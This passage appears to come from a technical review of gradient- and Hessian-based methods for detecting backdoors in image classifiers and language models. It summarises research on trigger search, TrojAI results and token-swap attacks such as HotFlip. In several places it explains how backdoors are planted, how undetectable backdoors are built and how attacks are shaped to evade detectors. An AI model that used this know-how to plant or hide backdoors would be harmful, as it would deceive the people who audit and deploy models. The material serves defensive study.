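For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, but finding the directions in which the loss curves upward most doesn't require computing them all. These directions are the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, and the Lanczos algorithm can estimate them from a few products Hv. Differentiating ∇L·v with respect to the image, with v held fixed, gives each product. Each step takes about as much computation as two gradients.

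*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) proposed this matrix as a test for poisoned training data. A trigger changes the image a little but raises the loss a lot. If the loss gradient at the clean image is close to zero, the quadratic term has to account for the rise. When the trigger δ lies along an eigenvector of H and raises the loss by ΔL, the eigenvalue must be 2ΔL/‖δ‖². For a trigger that turns nine pixels from black to white and raises the loss by 10, the eigenvalue is about 2.2. A smaller trigger with the same effect would need a larger eigenvalue.

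The argument treats the loss as quadratic all the way from the clean image to the triggered one. This was roughly true for a simple linear classifier that Granziol and Flynn trained on MNIST digits. They added a small cross to the corner of 10% of the images that did not show a zero and relabelled those images as zeros. The trigger worked on 79.8% of images and was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. Subtracting that eigenvector's component from the input images disabled much of the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

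ReLU networks are less promising, because their Hessian contains little that the gradients don't. Within an activation region every logit is linear, so its second derivatives are all zero. The loss still curves, but only because of softmax:

H = Jᵀ(diag(P) − PPᵀ)J

J is the Jacobian of the logits and P is the list of class probabilities. Both are computed from the same image, and the inactive toy unit affects neither, so the Hessian misses it too.

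The Hessian does have one advantage over the loss gradient in that it shrinks more slowly as the network becomes confident. If there are two classes and the network gives the less likely one probability q, the squared length of the loss gradient is proportional to q², while the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to q. At q = 0.001, the eigenvalue is about 1,000 times as large as the squared length of the gradient.

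In deep networks, Granziol and Flynn found that the trigger appeared in the top eigenvector only when the attacker had poisoned enough of the training data. As they reduced the share of poisoned data for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, the trigger disappeared from the eigenvector well before the attack stopped working. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet behaved the same way, though its eigenvectors showed the trigger less precisely. Their theory covers only linear regression, and they tested only triggers that add the same pattern to every image.

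### The near-clone regime

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers an explanation for attacks that work without leaving visible curvature. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, a method simple enough to solve exactly, as a model of very wide neural networks. Its prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and the weights α_i fit the labels subject to a penalty that keeps the function smooth. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², the input Hessian is

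H = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f

The first term curves the loss in a single direction, with eigenvalue ‖∇f‖². Granziol calls this the spike.

Suppose the attacker adds m poisoned examples that are nearly copies of one input ζ, all with the target label 1. Suppose also that these examples alone determine how the prediction and its gradient change at a triggered input x₀. If k(ζ, ζ) = 1, the attack's effect on the prediction is

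Δf = k(x₀, ζ) × m/(c + m)

where c is the penalty strength multiplied by the number of training examples. The spike is R(Δf)², where R depends only on the kernel and the two inputs. While m is small compared with c, doubling the number of poisoned examples roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the spike. A weak attack is therefore much harder to see than a strong one.

The factor R can also be close to zero. For the Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) and R = r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between x₀ and ζ and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. In Granziol's near-clone regime, r is much smaller than ℓ. The poisoned examples raise a bump in f centred on ζ, and a triggered input near the top of the bump gets almost the full effect, although the slope there is close to zero.

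For example, let ℓ = 1 and m/(c + m) = 0.9. At r = 1, the effect is 0.55 and the spike is 0.30. At r = 0.1, the effect rises to 0.90 but the spike falls to 0.008, about 37 times smaller. With a linear kernel, R doesn't shrink in this way, so there is no such regime.

The formula for the spike leaves out the second term of the Hessian, (f − y)∇²f. In the near-clone regime this term can be larger than the spike, but it is almost the same in every direction, so it doesn't reveal the trigger's direction. The result is also limited in practice because it describes curvature at a triggered input, and defenders usually don't have one.

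It is also uncertain how often deep networks are in this regime. Granziol compared the late-layer features of clean and triggered images in a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poisoned data. For the nine other classes, the average features of clean images were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. Triggered images therefore become similar to the target class inside the network, but this makes the slope with respect to the pixels small only if the features don't change too quickly with the pixels.

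The deep-network experiments broadly agree with the theory. Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-shaped trigger, and in one setting computed the Hessian from clean images only. Attacks again became effective at a lower share of poisoned training data than was needed for the trigger to appear in the top eigenvector. The trigger did appear there at higher shares, which suggests that trained backdoors are often more active on clean images than the toy unit is.

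Checking only the top eigenvector can miss a strong backdoor, since at some poisoning rates the trigger best matched the second or third eigenvector. But image warping that is hard to see left a visible grid pattern with only 0.1% of the data poisoned. Granziol measured success by comparing eigenvectors with a known trigger, whereas a defender would have to recognise an unknown one.

Penalising the squared loss gradient during training weakened the backdoor, but not reliably. With 2% of the data poisoned, the strongest penalty reduced the trigger's success rate to 6.6%, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Training for five times as long raised clean accuracy to 79.1%, but also raised the trigger's success rate to 70.7%.

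### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test, even one that uses derivatives, can detect certain backdoors. They compare an honest training procedure with one that also plants a backdoor and produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

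The guarantee comes in two strengths, depending on what the tester can see. The weaker one, black-box undetectability, applies when the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier can be given such a backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key to the backdoor they constructed, even someone who can read the weights can't efficiently find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This rules out finding the trigger by feeding in noise, as in titration, or by optimising an input. Someone might still be able to notice the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

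White-box undetectability means that a tester who has the whole network and its training data still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The proofs cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. For networks with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find certain faint, sparse patterns in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

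In these networks, no score based on input gradients, Hessians or noise can reliably reveal the backdoor. Such a score is quick to compute from the weights, so if it separated backdoored networks from clean ones, it would also solve a problem that the proof assumes is hard. The same reasoning applies to any other test that is quick to compute from the weights, including tests not yet invented.

The result also limits what a robustness test can establish. Suppose honest training produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. If that training procedure has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish the two classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

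The white-box proofs do not cover deep networks that learn all their weights by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorems also do not imply that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Most backdoors in this literature come from adding a pattern to some training images, which gives them no cryptographic protection.

Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. A buyer can require proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. A buyer can also average the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, which neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise. However, more noise reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

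### Searching for the trigger

The main alternative to a local test is to search for the trigger itself. Trigger search also uses input gradients, but it recomputes them after every step, as DeepFool does, so it can move far from the original images without relying on a single linear prediction.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known early method. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

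x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

For each class t, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a starting mask and pattern, and apply them to a batch of clean images.
2. Compute the average loss with t as the label for every image, and add a penalty for the size of the mask.
3. Differentiate the total with respect to the mask and the pattern, and change both slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat until the pattern sends nearly all the images to class t with as small a mask as possible.

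Sending every image to a backdoor's target class should take a much smaller change than sending them all to an ordinary class. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the masks and flags any class whose mask is unusually small, using the kind of anomaly index that NeuronInspect later applied to heatmaps.

The defender needs the weights, a set of clean images and a separate search for every class. The computation grows steeply when the search has to cover more than the target class. An object detector, for example, finds and labels many objects in one picture, so the defender has to search over which object to alter, which label to aim for and where to put the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. It reports that Neural Cleanse and similar methods took an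 average of 50 hours to check one object detector, when the time limit was ten minutes.

Teams in the programme reduced the computation needed by abandoning unpromising searches early. K-Arm works on one class at a time and favours classes whose candidate trigger is small or shrinking quickly. It occasionally returns to the others, because the true target class doesn't always look the most promising at first. This cut the search time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. For object detectors, ODSCAN first tries to change all the predicted boxes at once, then concentrates on those that respond most. It takes a few hundred seconds per network.

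Trigger search can still fail for the same reason as a single gradient. In the toy classifier, the search gets no information about the backdoor until the hidden unit activates, and random starting values almost never activate it. Trained backdoors usually provide more information. One TrojAI team said that gradient-based searches succeed because many backdoored networks respond gradually around triggered inputs. The team then built an attack that reshapes this response, and such searches no longer found the backdoor.

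The search also depends on the kind of trigger the defender expects. A penalty on the mask's size suits a small patch but not a photographic filter, which changes every pixel. Reese and colleagues list other difficulties, including triggers that vary from image to image, several triggers with the same target class, and triggers that resemble ordinary image content.

### What the TrojAI tests found

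TrojAI began in 2020 and ran its tests in rounds, each with a different task or collection of networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on networks that the detectors' developers had not seen. The programme's main measure became AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a backdoored network above a clean one (0.5 for random guessing).

One main group of detectors searched for triggers, and the other looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. A team including Erichson and Mahoney, two of the researchers behind the titration score, took the second approach. They computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as averages, norms and singular values, and trained a classifier on them to recognise backdoored networks. The classifier's AUC was 0.99 in the first malware-detection round and in a round with game-playing agents, but 0.72 in a later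 malware round.

Another team used weight gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights instead of the input. The team computed them on inputs carrying candidate triggers and gave histograms of them to a trained detector. Compared with using histograms of the weights themselves, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 in an image-classification round and from 0.67 to 0.91 in a round with networks that detect malicious PDF files.

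The method then failed completely on object detectors. The table compares several methods in that round, held in February 2023.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weight gradients on inputs with candidate triggers | 0.51 |
| Linear classifier applied to the weights | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Statistics of the weights | 0.75 |
| Patterns of misclassification on inputs with candidate triggers | 0.76 |
| Trigger search with ODSCAN | 0.93 |

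Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons why weight gradients failed. The candidate triggers may not have activated the backdoors, in which case the gradients contained nothing useful. Or the round's triggers may have been so varied that they left no consistent pattern in the weights. If the first explanation is right, the method works only as well as the trigger search that supplies its inputs.

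In the image-classification round, the linear classifier applied to the weights outperformed the only trigger search listed, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 0.86. Weight-based detectors are also fast, because they need no optimisation for each suspicious network. But they must be trained on many clean and backdoored networks of a similar kind, and they became less accurate as networks grew larger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the most successful approach overall, especially for the larger networks in later rounds.

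Input gradients at clean inputs worked well in one setting. A team studied agents that move through a simulated world containing lava and computed the Jacobians of their outputs at ordinary observations. In an illustrated example, the clean agent's gradients contained negative contributions that steered it away from the lava, while the backdoored agent's did not. A detector trained on known clean and backdoored agents reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a randomised version of the world without retuning. These backdoors evidently changed the agents' responses to ordinary inputs as well. The detector was also trained on many similar agents, which someone checking a single downloaded network would not have.

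### Triggers in networks that nobody tampered with

Finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for triggers in 54 ordinary pre-trained networks from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network.

They based the search on 20 known types of attack. For each, they optimised a trigger of the same general form and accepted it only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding planted attack. One patch covered 0.9% of the image and made a standard ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%, so finding a small trigger does not show that a network has been tampered with.

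On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural backdoor patches worked on 88% of images on average. Replacing half of the image with part of another worked on 99.95%, but this is little evidence of a hidden weakness, because so much of the original picture is gone. Slight warping worked on only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues concluded that natural backdoors of this type do not occur in practice.

The training data appear to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the same dataset, and each network's trigger worked on the other two 81% to 96% of the time. The researchers suspect that the networks learn the same superficial features, such as colours or textures that happen to be common in one class. Architecture also matters. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, but a trigger found on the transformer worked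 72% of the time on the ResNet-50 and showed recognisable features of the target class.

This is a problem for any detector that reports a backdoor whenever it finds a strong trigger. The search by Tao and colleagues would have flagged all 54 clean networks. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the natural backdoors, but each could still cause a false alarm. A weaker search causes fewer of these false alarms only because it misses real vulnerabilities.

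Some researchers have tried to use activations, the values that neurons compute inside the network, to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, takes clean images of two classes and finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the classes, also swap the network's predictions. It then does the same for images of the first class with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the trigger probably exploits an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

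FeatureRE, also from the programme, searches for triggers using a pattern that its developers observed in activations. In backdoored networks, the features that the trigger produces lie on a hyperplane at right angles to the ordinary features. The method could therefore find some triggers that change an image's overall style, which a search for small patches would miss. Its detection accuracy was 93%. The feature distances that Granziol measured suggest that the method may be limited when triggered images end up very close to ordinary images of the target class, because the later layers may then contain little that separates the two.

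Someone deciding whether to use a network may care less about where a trigger came from than about whether it works. An attacker can exploit a natural backdoor without having had access to training. Methods designed to remove planted backdoors mostly failed on natural ones, because the network learned the responsible features from clean data. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network on images with newly found patch triggers worked better, reducing the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

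## Language models, where every change of input is large

A trigger search on images changes pixel values a little at a time. Text doesn't allow this, because a language model reads it as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a user can replace it with another but can't alter it by 1%.

Inside the model, however, the numbers are continuous. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. It then uses the embeddings to compute a logit Z_t(x) for every token t that could follow the text x. A language model is therefore a classifier with one class per token, and its logits have gradients with respect to the embeddings.

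### Predicting the effect of a swap

Let e(a) be the embedding of the token a at some position in the text, and let g be the gradient of Z_t with respect to that embedding. Replacing a with b changes the embedding by e(b) − e(a), so the linear prediction is

ΔZ_t ≈ g·[e(b) − e(a)]

One-hot vectors give the same result. A one-hot vector has an entry for each vocabulary token, 1 for the token present and 0 for the rest, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's embedding. By the chain rule, the logit's derivative with respect to entry b is g·e(b). The swap raises entry b from 0 to 1 and lowers entry a from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the logit is g·e(b) − g·e(a). One backward pass computes g at every position, and dot products then score every possible replacement.

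Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, (u, v), and the logit depends on one token through Z = 2u − v². In the text, that token is "good", with the embedding (1, 0.5), so Z is 1.75 and the gradient is (2, −1). The table shows three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.8, 0.9) | −0.8 | −0.96 |
| great | (1.3, −0.5) | +1.6 | +0.6 |
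| superb | (1.1, −1.5) | +2.2 | −1.8 |

The prediction is roughly right for "fine", the closest word to "good". For "great" it has the right sign but is much too large. It ranks "superb" first, although that swap actually lowers the logit the most.

With pixels, a smaller step would reduce the error. The error a tenth of the way from "good" to "fine" is 0.0016 instead of 0.16, but no token has an embedding at that point. The vocabulary is finite, so the distance to a token's nearest neighbour sets a lower limit on the size of any swap. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) defines the smallest possible perturbation this way, and *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) does the same using cosine similarity. With one-hot vectors, every swap has length √2, so near neighbours can't be distinguished from distant ones.

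Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *HotFlip* and used it to attack a classifier that reads news articles character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article moved the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. HotFlip estimates the best single-character change with one forward and one backward pass. Trying every such change in a text of 1,000 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take about 70,000 forward passes. To make several changes, the attack recomputes the gradient after each one, as DeepFool does, and keeps the ten most promising altered texts. With at most 10% of the characters changed, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

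These results show that the estimate is good enough to find damaging flips, but they don't show that its values are accurate. A single flip can greatly change how the classifier represents a word. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar internal representations were "moral", "Moral" and "coral".

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training against small changes to the embeddings gave limited protection against real flips. It reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%, while training on HotFlip's own examples, which had the advantage of using the same kind of change as the test, reduced it to 69.3%. Attacks on a classifier that reads whole words were much harder, because swapping a word can change the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. When the researchers allowed only close synonyms with the same part of speech, they found 41 adversarial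 examples, for 2% of the correctly classified sentences.

### How wrong the prediction can be

Researchers do not appear to have published a direct measurement of this error, which would compare a language model's logits after each token swap with those predicted from the gradient at its input embeddings. The closest evidence comes from attribution patching, which applies the same formula inside the network. It approximates activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts that differ in, say, one name, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the output's gradient with respect to the activation by the difference between the two activations.

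The estimate can fail in several ways. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gradually moved an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is quadratic, and one Hessian-vector product can compute that part. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components produced 80% of the error, which suggests measuring those few exactly and using the gradient for the rest.

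Such corrections may not be enough for every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found almost no correlation (0.089). For one type of altered instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

The error could be even larger for gradients at the input embeddings, since a change there passes through every layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a test that could measure this error. The test computes the gradient of the predicted token's logit at a hidden layer, then adds 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a perturbation to that layer and reruns the rest of the model. Running it on the embeddings, with real token swaps as the perturbations, would measure the error of the full swap and how it builds up as more of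 the swap is added.

### Sampling with an inaccurate guess

A method can also use the linear prediction without relying on its accuracy. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would choose a particular token t on random inputs, when the probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary random sampling would usually not produce t at all.

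Their gradient-based method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It draws inputs from a distribution q that makes t more likely than the original distribution p does. At position i, it chooses token v with probability

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T)

where the score s_i(v) is the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of the derivative of Z_t(x) with respect to the one-hot entry for v at position i. A lower temperature T gives the scores more influence. The formula doesn't subtract the derivative for the token already present, because this would shift the scores of all candidates at that position equally and leave the probabilities unchanged.

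The scores depend on q and q depends on the scores, so the method improves them together:

1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes q equal to p.
2. Draw 256 inputs from q and compute the gradient of Z_t at each.
3. Average the gradients and combine them with those of earlier batches, giving each older batch 0.9 times the weight of the next.
4. Compute a new q from these scores and return to step 2, for 256 batches in all.

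Each input drawn from q counts as p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs t and as zero if it doesn't, and the average of these values is the estimate of t's probability. Suppose the model outputs t on one in a million inputs under p, and q makes each of those inputs 10,000 times as likely. About one draw in a hundred then produces t, and each such draw counts as 1/10,000, so the average is again about one in a million.

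This correction uses only the exact values of p and q, which are known, and the token that the model actually chooses, not the gradient. The exponential is never zero, so q can produce every input that p can. If the linear guess is poor, the estimate is still correct on average but much less precise, because most runs return values close to zero and a few return values that are far too large.

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers, a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and smooth activation functions. They used eight input distributions with independently chosen tokens. These included hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words, Spanish text and capital letters following "He screamed" or "She screamed". For each model and distribution, they usually chose 256 target tokens and found their true probabilities by running the model on 4.3 billion random inputs.

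They compared ITGIS with three other methods:

- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** changes one token of an input at a time. The gradient suggests a replacement, and the method then runs the model on the new input and accepts or rejects the swap with a probability that depends on the actual logit.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and recombines them to create billions of artificial samples.
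- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** fits a bell curve to the gap between t's logit and the largest logit.

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The constant is the best single guess for all the target tokens, and ordinary sampling would do about as well.

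| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

ITGIS was the best method for the one-layer model but, unlike MHIS, it became worse with each larger model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and depending more on combinations of tokens. ITGIS scores each token separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "t is likely if the last two tokens are the same".

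In one distribution, for example, prompts pair letters with words, as in "A for American R for Return", and end with a random letter and "for". To continue the pattern, a model has to find the word that went with that letter earlier, so the effect of one token depends on another. On these prompts, ITGIS's loss rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, close to the constant's 2.50, while MHIS's loss fell from 1.23 to 0.55. But ITGIS still did better than MHIS on Spanish text with four layers (1.66 compared with 2.19), so model size is not the only factor.

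Both gradient-based methods have to find some inputs that produce t. Wu and Hilton point out that the methods are likely to return zero when such inputs are very hard to find. An example would be a backdoor that affects the gradient only when the trigger is almost complete. Wu and Hilton hope that methods like QLD, which don't search for inputs, will eventually help in such cases, although QLD was less accurate in these tests. The experiments also covered only small models and single-token outputs, whereas harmful behaviour usually involves long answers.

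### An exact linear map at one input

If larger models are less linear, it may seem surprising that a linear map can reproduce their output almost exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The method runs the model normally on an input x* but treats some intermediate values as constants when it computes derivatives. The resulting matrices J_i⁺, one per input token, satisfy

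y* ≈ Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i*

where x_i* is the embedding of token i and y* is the model's final output vector, from which it computes the logits. With 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error was about one in a million.

Swish, an activation function used in many of these models, shows how this works. It multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x* = 1, the sigmoid is 0.731, so the output is 0.731. Holding the sigmoid at that value turns Swish into the linear function 0.731x, which matches Swish exactly at x* = 1. Golden similarly fixes the weights that attention layers use to combine information from different tokens, and the number by which each normalisation layer divides its input. This leaves a chain of linear operations.

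The fixed values are correct only for x*. At x = 2, the linear function gives 1.46 where Swish gives 1.76, and at x = −1 it gives −0.73 where Swish gives −0.27. In a full model, swapping one token also changes the attention weights and the normalisation, which the map does not account for. Golden states that the reconstruction fails even close to the original input, and recomputes the matrices for every new text.

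The map predicts the effect of small changes less accurately than the ordinary gradient does. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases Swish by 0.094. The ordinary derivative at 1 is 0.928, which predicts an increase of 0.093. The fixed-sigmoid function predicts 0.073 because it leaves out the change in the sigmoid. Unlike the map, the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the model's output when multiplied by the input, because it describes only how the output changes near x*.

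An exact match at one input is also easy to obtain, because for any nonzero vector x and any vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. Golden's matrices are useful for what they show about the computation at x*. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main input directions corresponded to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and their main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most".

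### Stability and factual reliability

Some recent methods look for unreliable answers by measuring derivatives inside the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound, which estimates how far the model's final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a tolerance ε. The bound is ε/‖J‖_F, where J is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the hidden state, and

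‖J‖_F² = Σ_i P_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

Here P_i is the probability of token i, w_i is the list of output weights that produces its logit, and μ is the average of the w_i, weighted by P_i.

The bound limits how much the probabilities can change, but it doesn't measure how easily the top token can change. In a tie between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, or among 1,000 tokens with 0.001 each, the slightest change could decide the winner. Yet if every w_i is the same distance from μ, the bound is about 22 times larger for the 1,000-way tie. Similarly, in experiments on 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with how widely the probabilities were spread and −0.40 with the margin between the top two logits. Among 360 confident predictions, its correlation with the margin was 0.62, so it is more informative there. However, the calculation starts from the final hidden state, so it doesn't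 measure how far a token swap would move that state.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, perturb the input embeddings themselves, to find false answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly. They take the model's own answer as the label and compute the loss on the name it contains, such as "Christopher Nolan". They then calculate the gradient g of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, add random noise to the embeddings, and calculate the gradient again as g′. The score is

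S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Their hypothesis is that false answers the model has memorised lie where the loss curves sharply, so noise turns the gradient further.

The tests used questions that the models answered consistently, where disagreement between answers is little help in detecting false ones. For two Llama models on three sets of questions, the score told false answers from true ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. Its AUC exceeded that of the best competing method every time, by 0.005 to 0.12. The score's correlation with directly measured curvature was 0.855.

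The theory behind it is less convincing. It assumes that g is zero without noise, in which case S would be zero too. In practice g isn't zero, and its length depends partly on the model's confidence, so the score doesn't measure curvature alone. Liew and colleagues report that the amount of noise changed the results by less than 2%, but their figures for Llama 2 on one set of questions range from 0.69 to 0.80. They acknowledge that the method may flag true but rarely mentioned facts, which a model also has to memorise.

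### Signals that backdoor detectors use

Most current backdoor detectors for language models don't use input gradients. Some need only the output. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags an answer when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. A fixed malicious answer can appear thousands of times during training, whereas each normal answer appears only a few times, so the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the malicious answer's tokens. ConfGuard detected nearly all triggered answers in most tests, but it would probably miss a backdoor that changes the topic or tone of an answer without using fixed wording.

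Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner also looks for memorised text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples, then ranks repeated phrases by their effect on the output probabilities and on attention. This works only if the model's outputs contain some information about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor.

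Other detectors examine the inside of the model. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that trigger words draw attention away from the rest of the sentence, and built one detector on this pattern and another on the distribution of logits. Simple classifiers trained on activations have detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, although an attacker who knows the classifier may be able to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, using features extracted from activations. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.

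*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares weights, activations and outputs directly. It adds backdoors to a four-billion-parameter model and compares each backdoored version with the original. Each method produces a list of words that should describe what changed. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, the table shows the best position, out of 72,558, of a whale-related word.

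| Signal | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No signal worked against every evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods. Their test is easier than real detection, because they knew which words to look for and had the original model for comparison.

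The results for weights and activations depend on derivatives, but not on input gradients. To translate a direction in one layer into words, both methods use a matrix based on the Jacobians from that layer to the last one, averaged over ordinary text. For the weights, using this matrix moved the whale words from 28th place to first. A simpler average of the Jacobians moved them down to 43rd, so the benefit depended on how the researchers estimated the matrix.

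Input gradients are more naturally suited to trigger inversion, the text version of trigger search, where a defender can use HotFlip's estimate to choose which token to try next. But the defender must know or guess what output the trigger should produce. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoided this requirement by ranking every token by how well its internal representation matched what the altered weights had learned to respond to. In one variant, they multiplied each token's embedding by an average Jacobian with respect to the input embeddings instead of running the model on each token.

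This shortcut never improved the ranking. For four backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase, running the model put the best trigger token at positions 5,772, 554, 1 and 28, while the Jacobian put it at 22,517, 794, 1 and 89. Using the embeddings without the Jacobian gave better positions in three of the four cases. One possible reason, which also appears in Golden's comparison, is that a Jacobian describes small changes around an input, so multiplying it by a whole embedding may not reproduce the model's response to that token.
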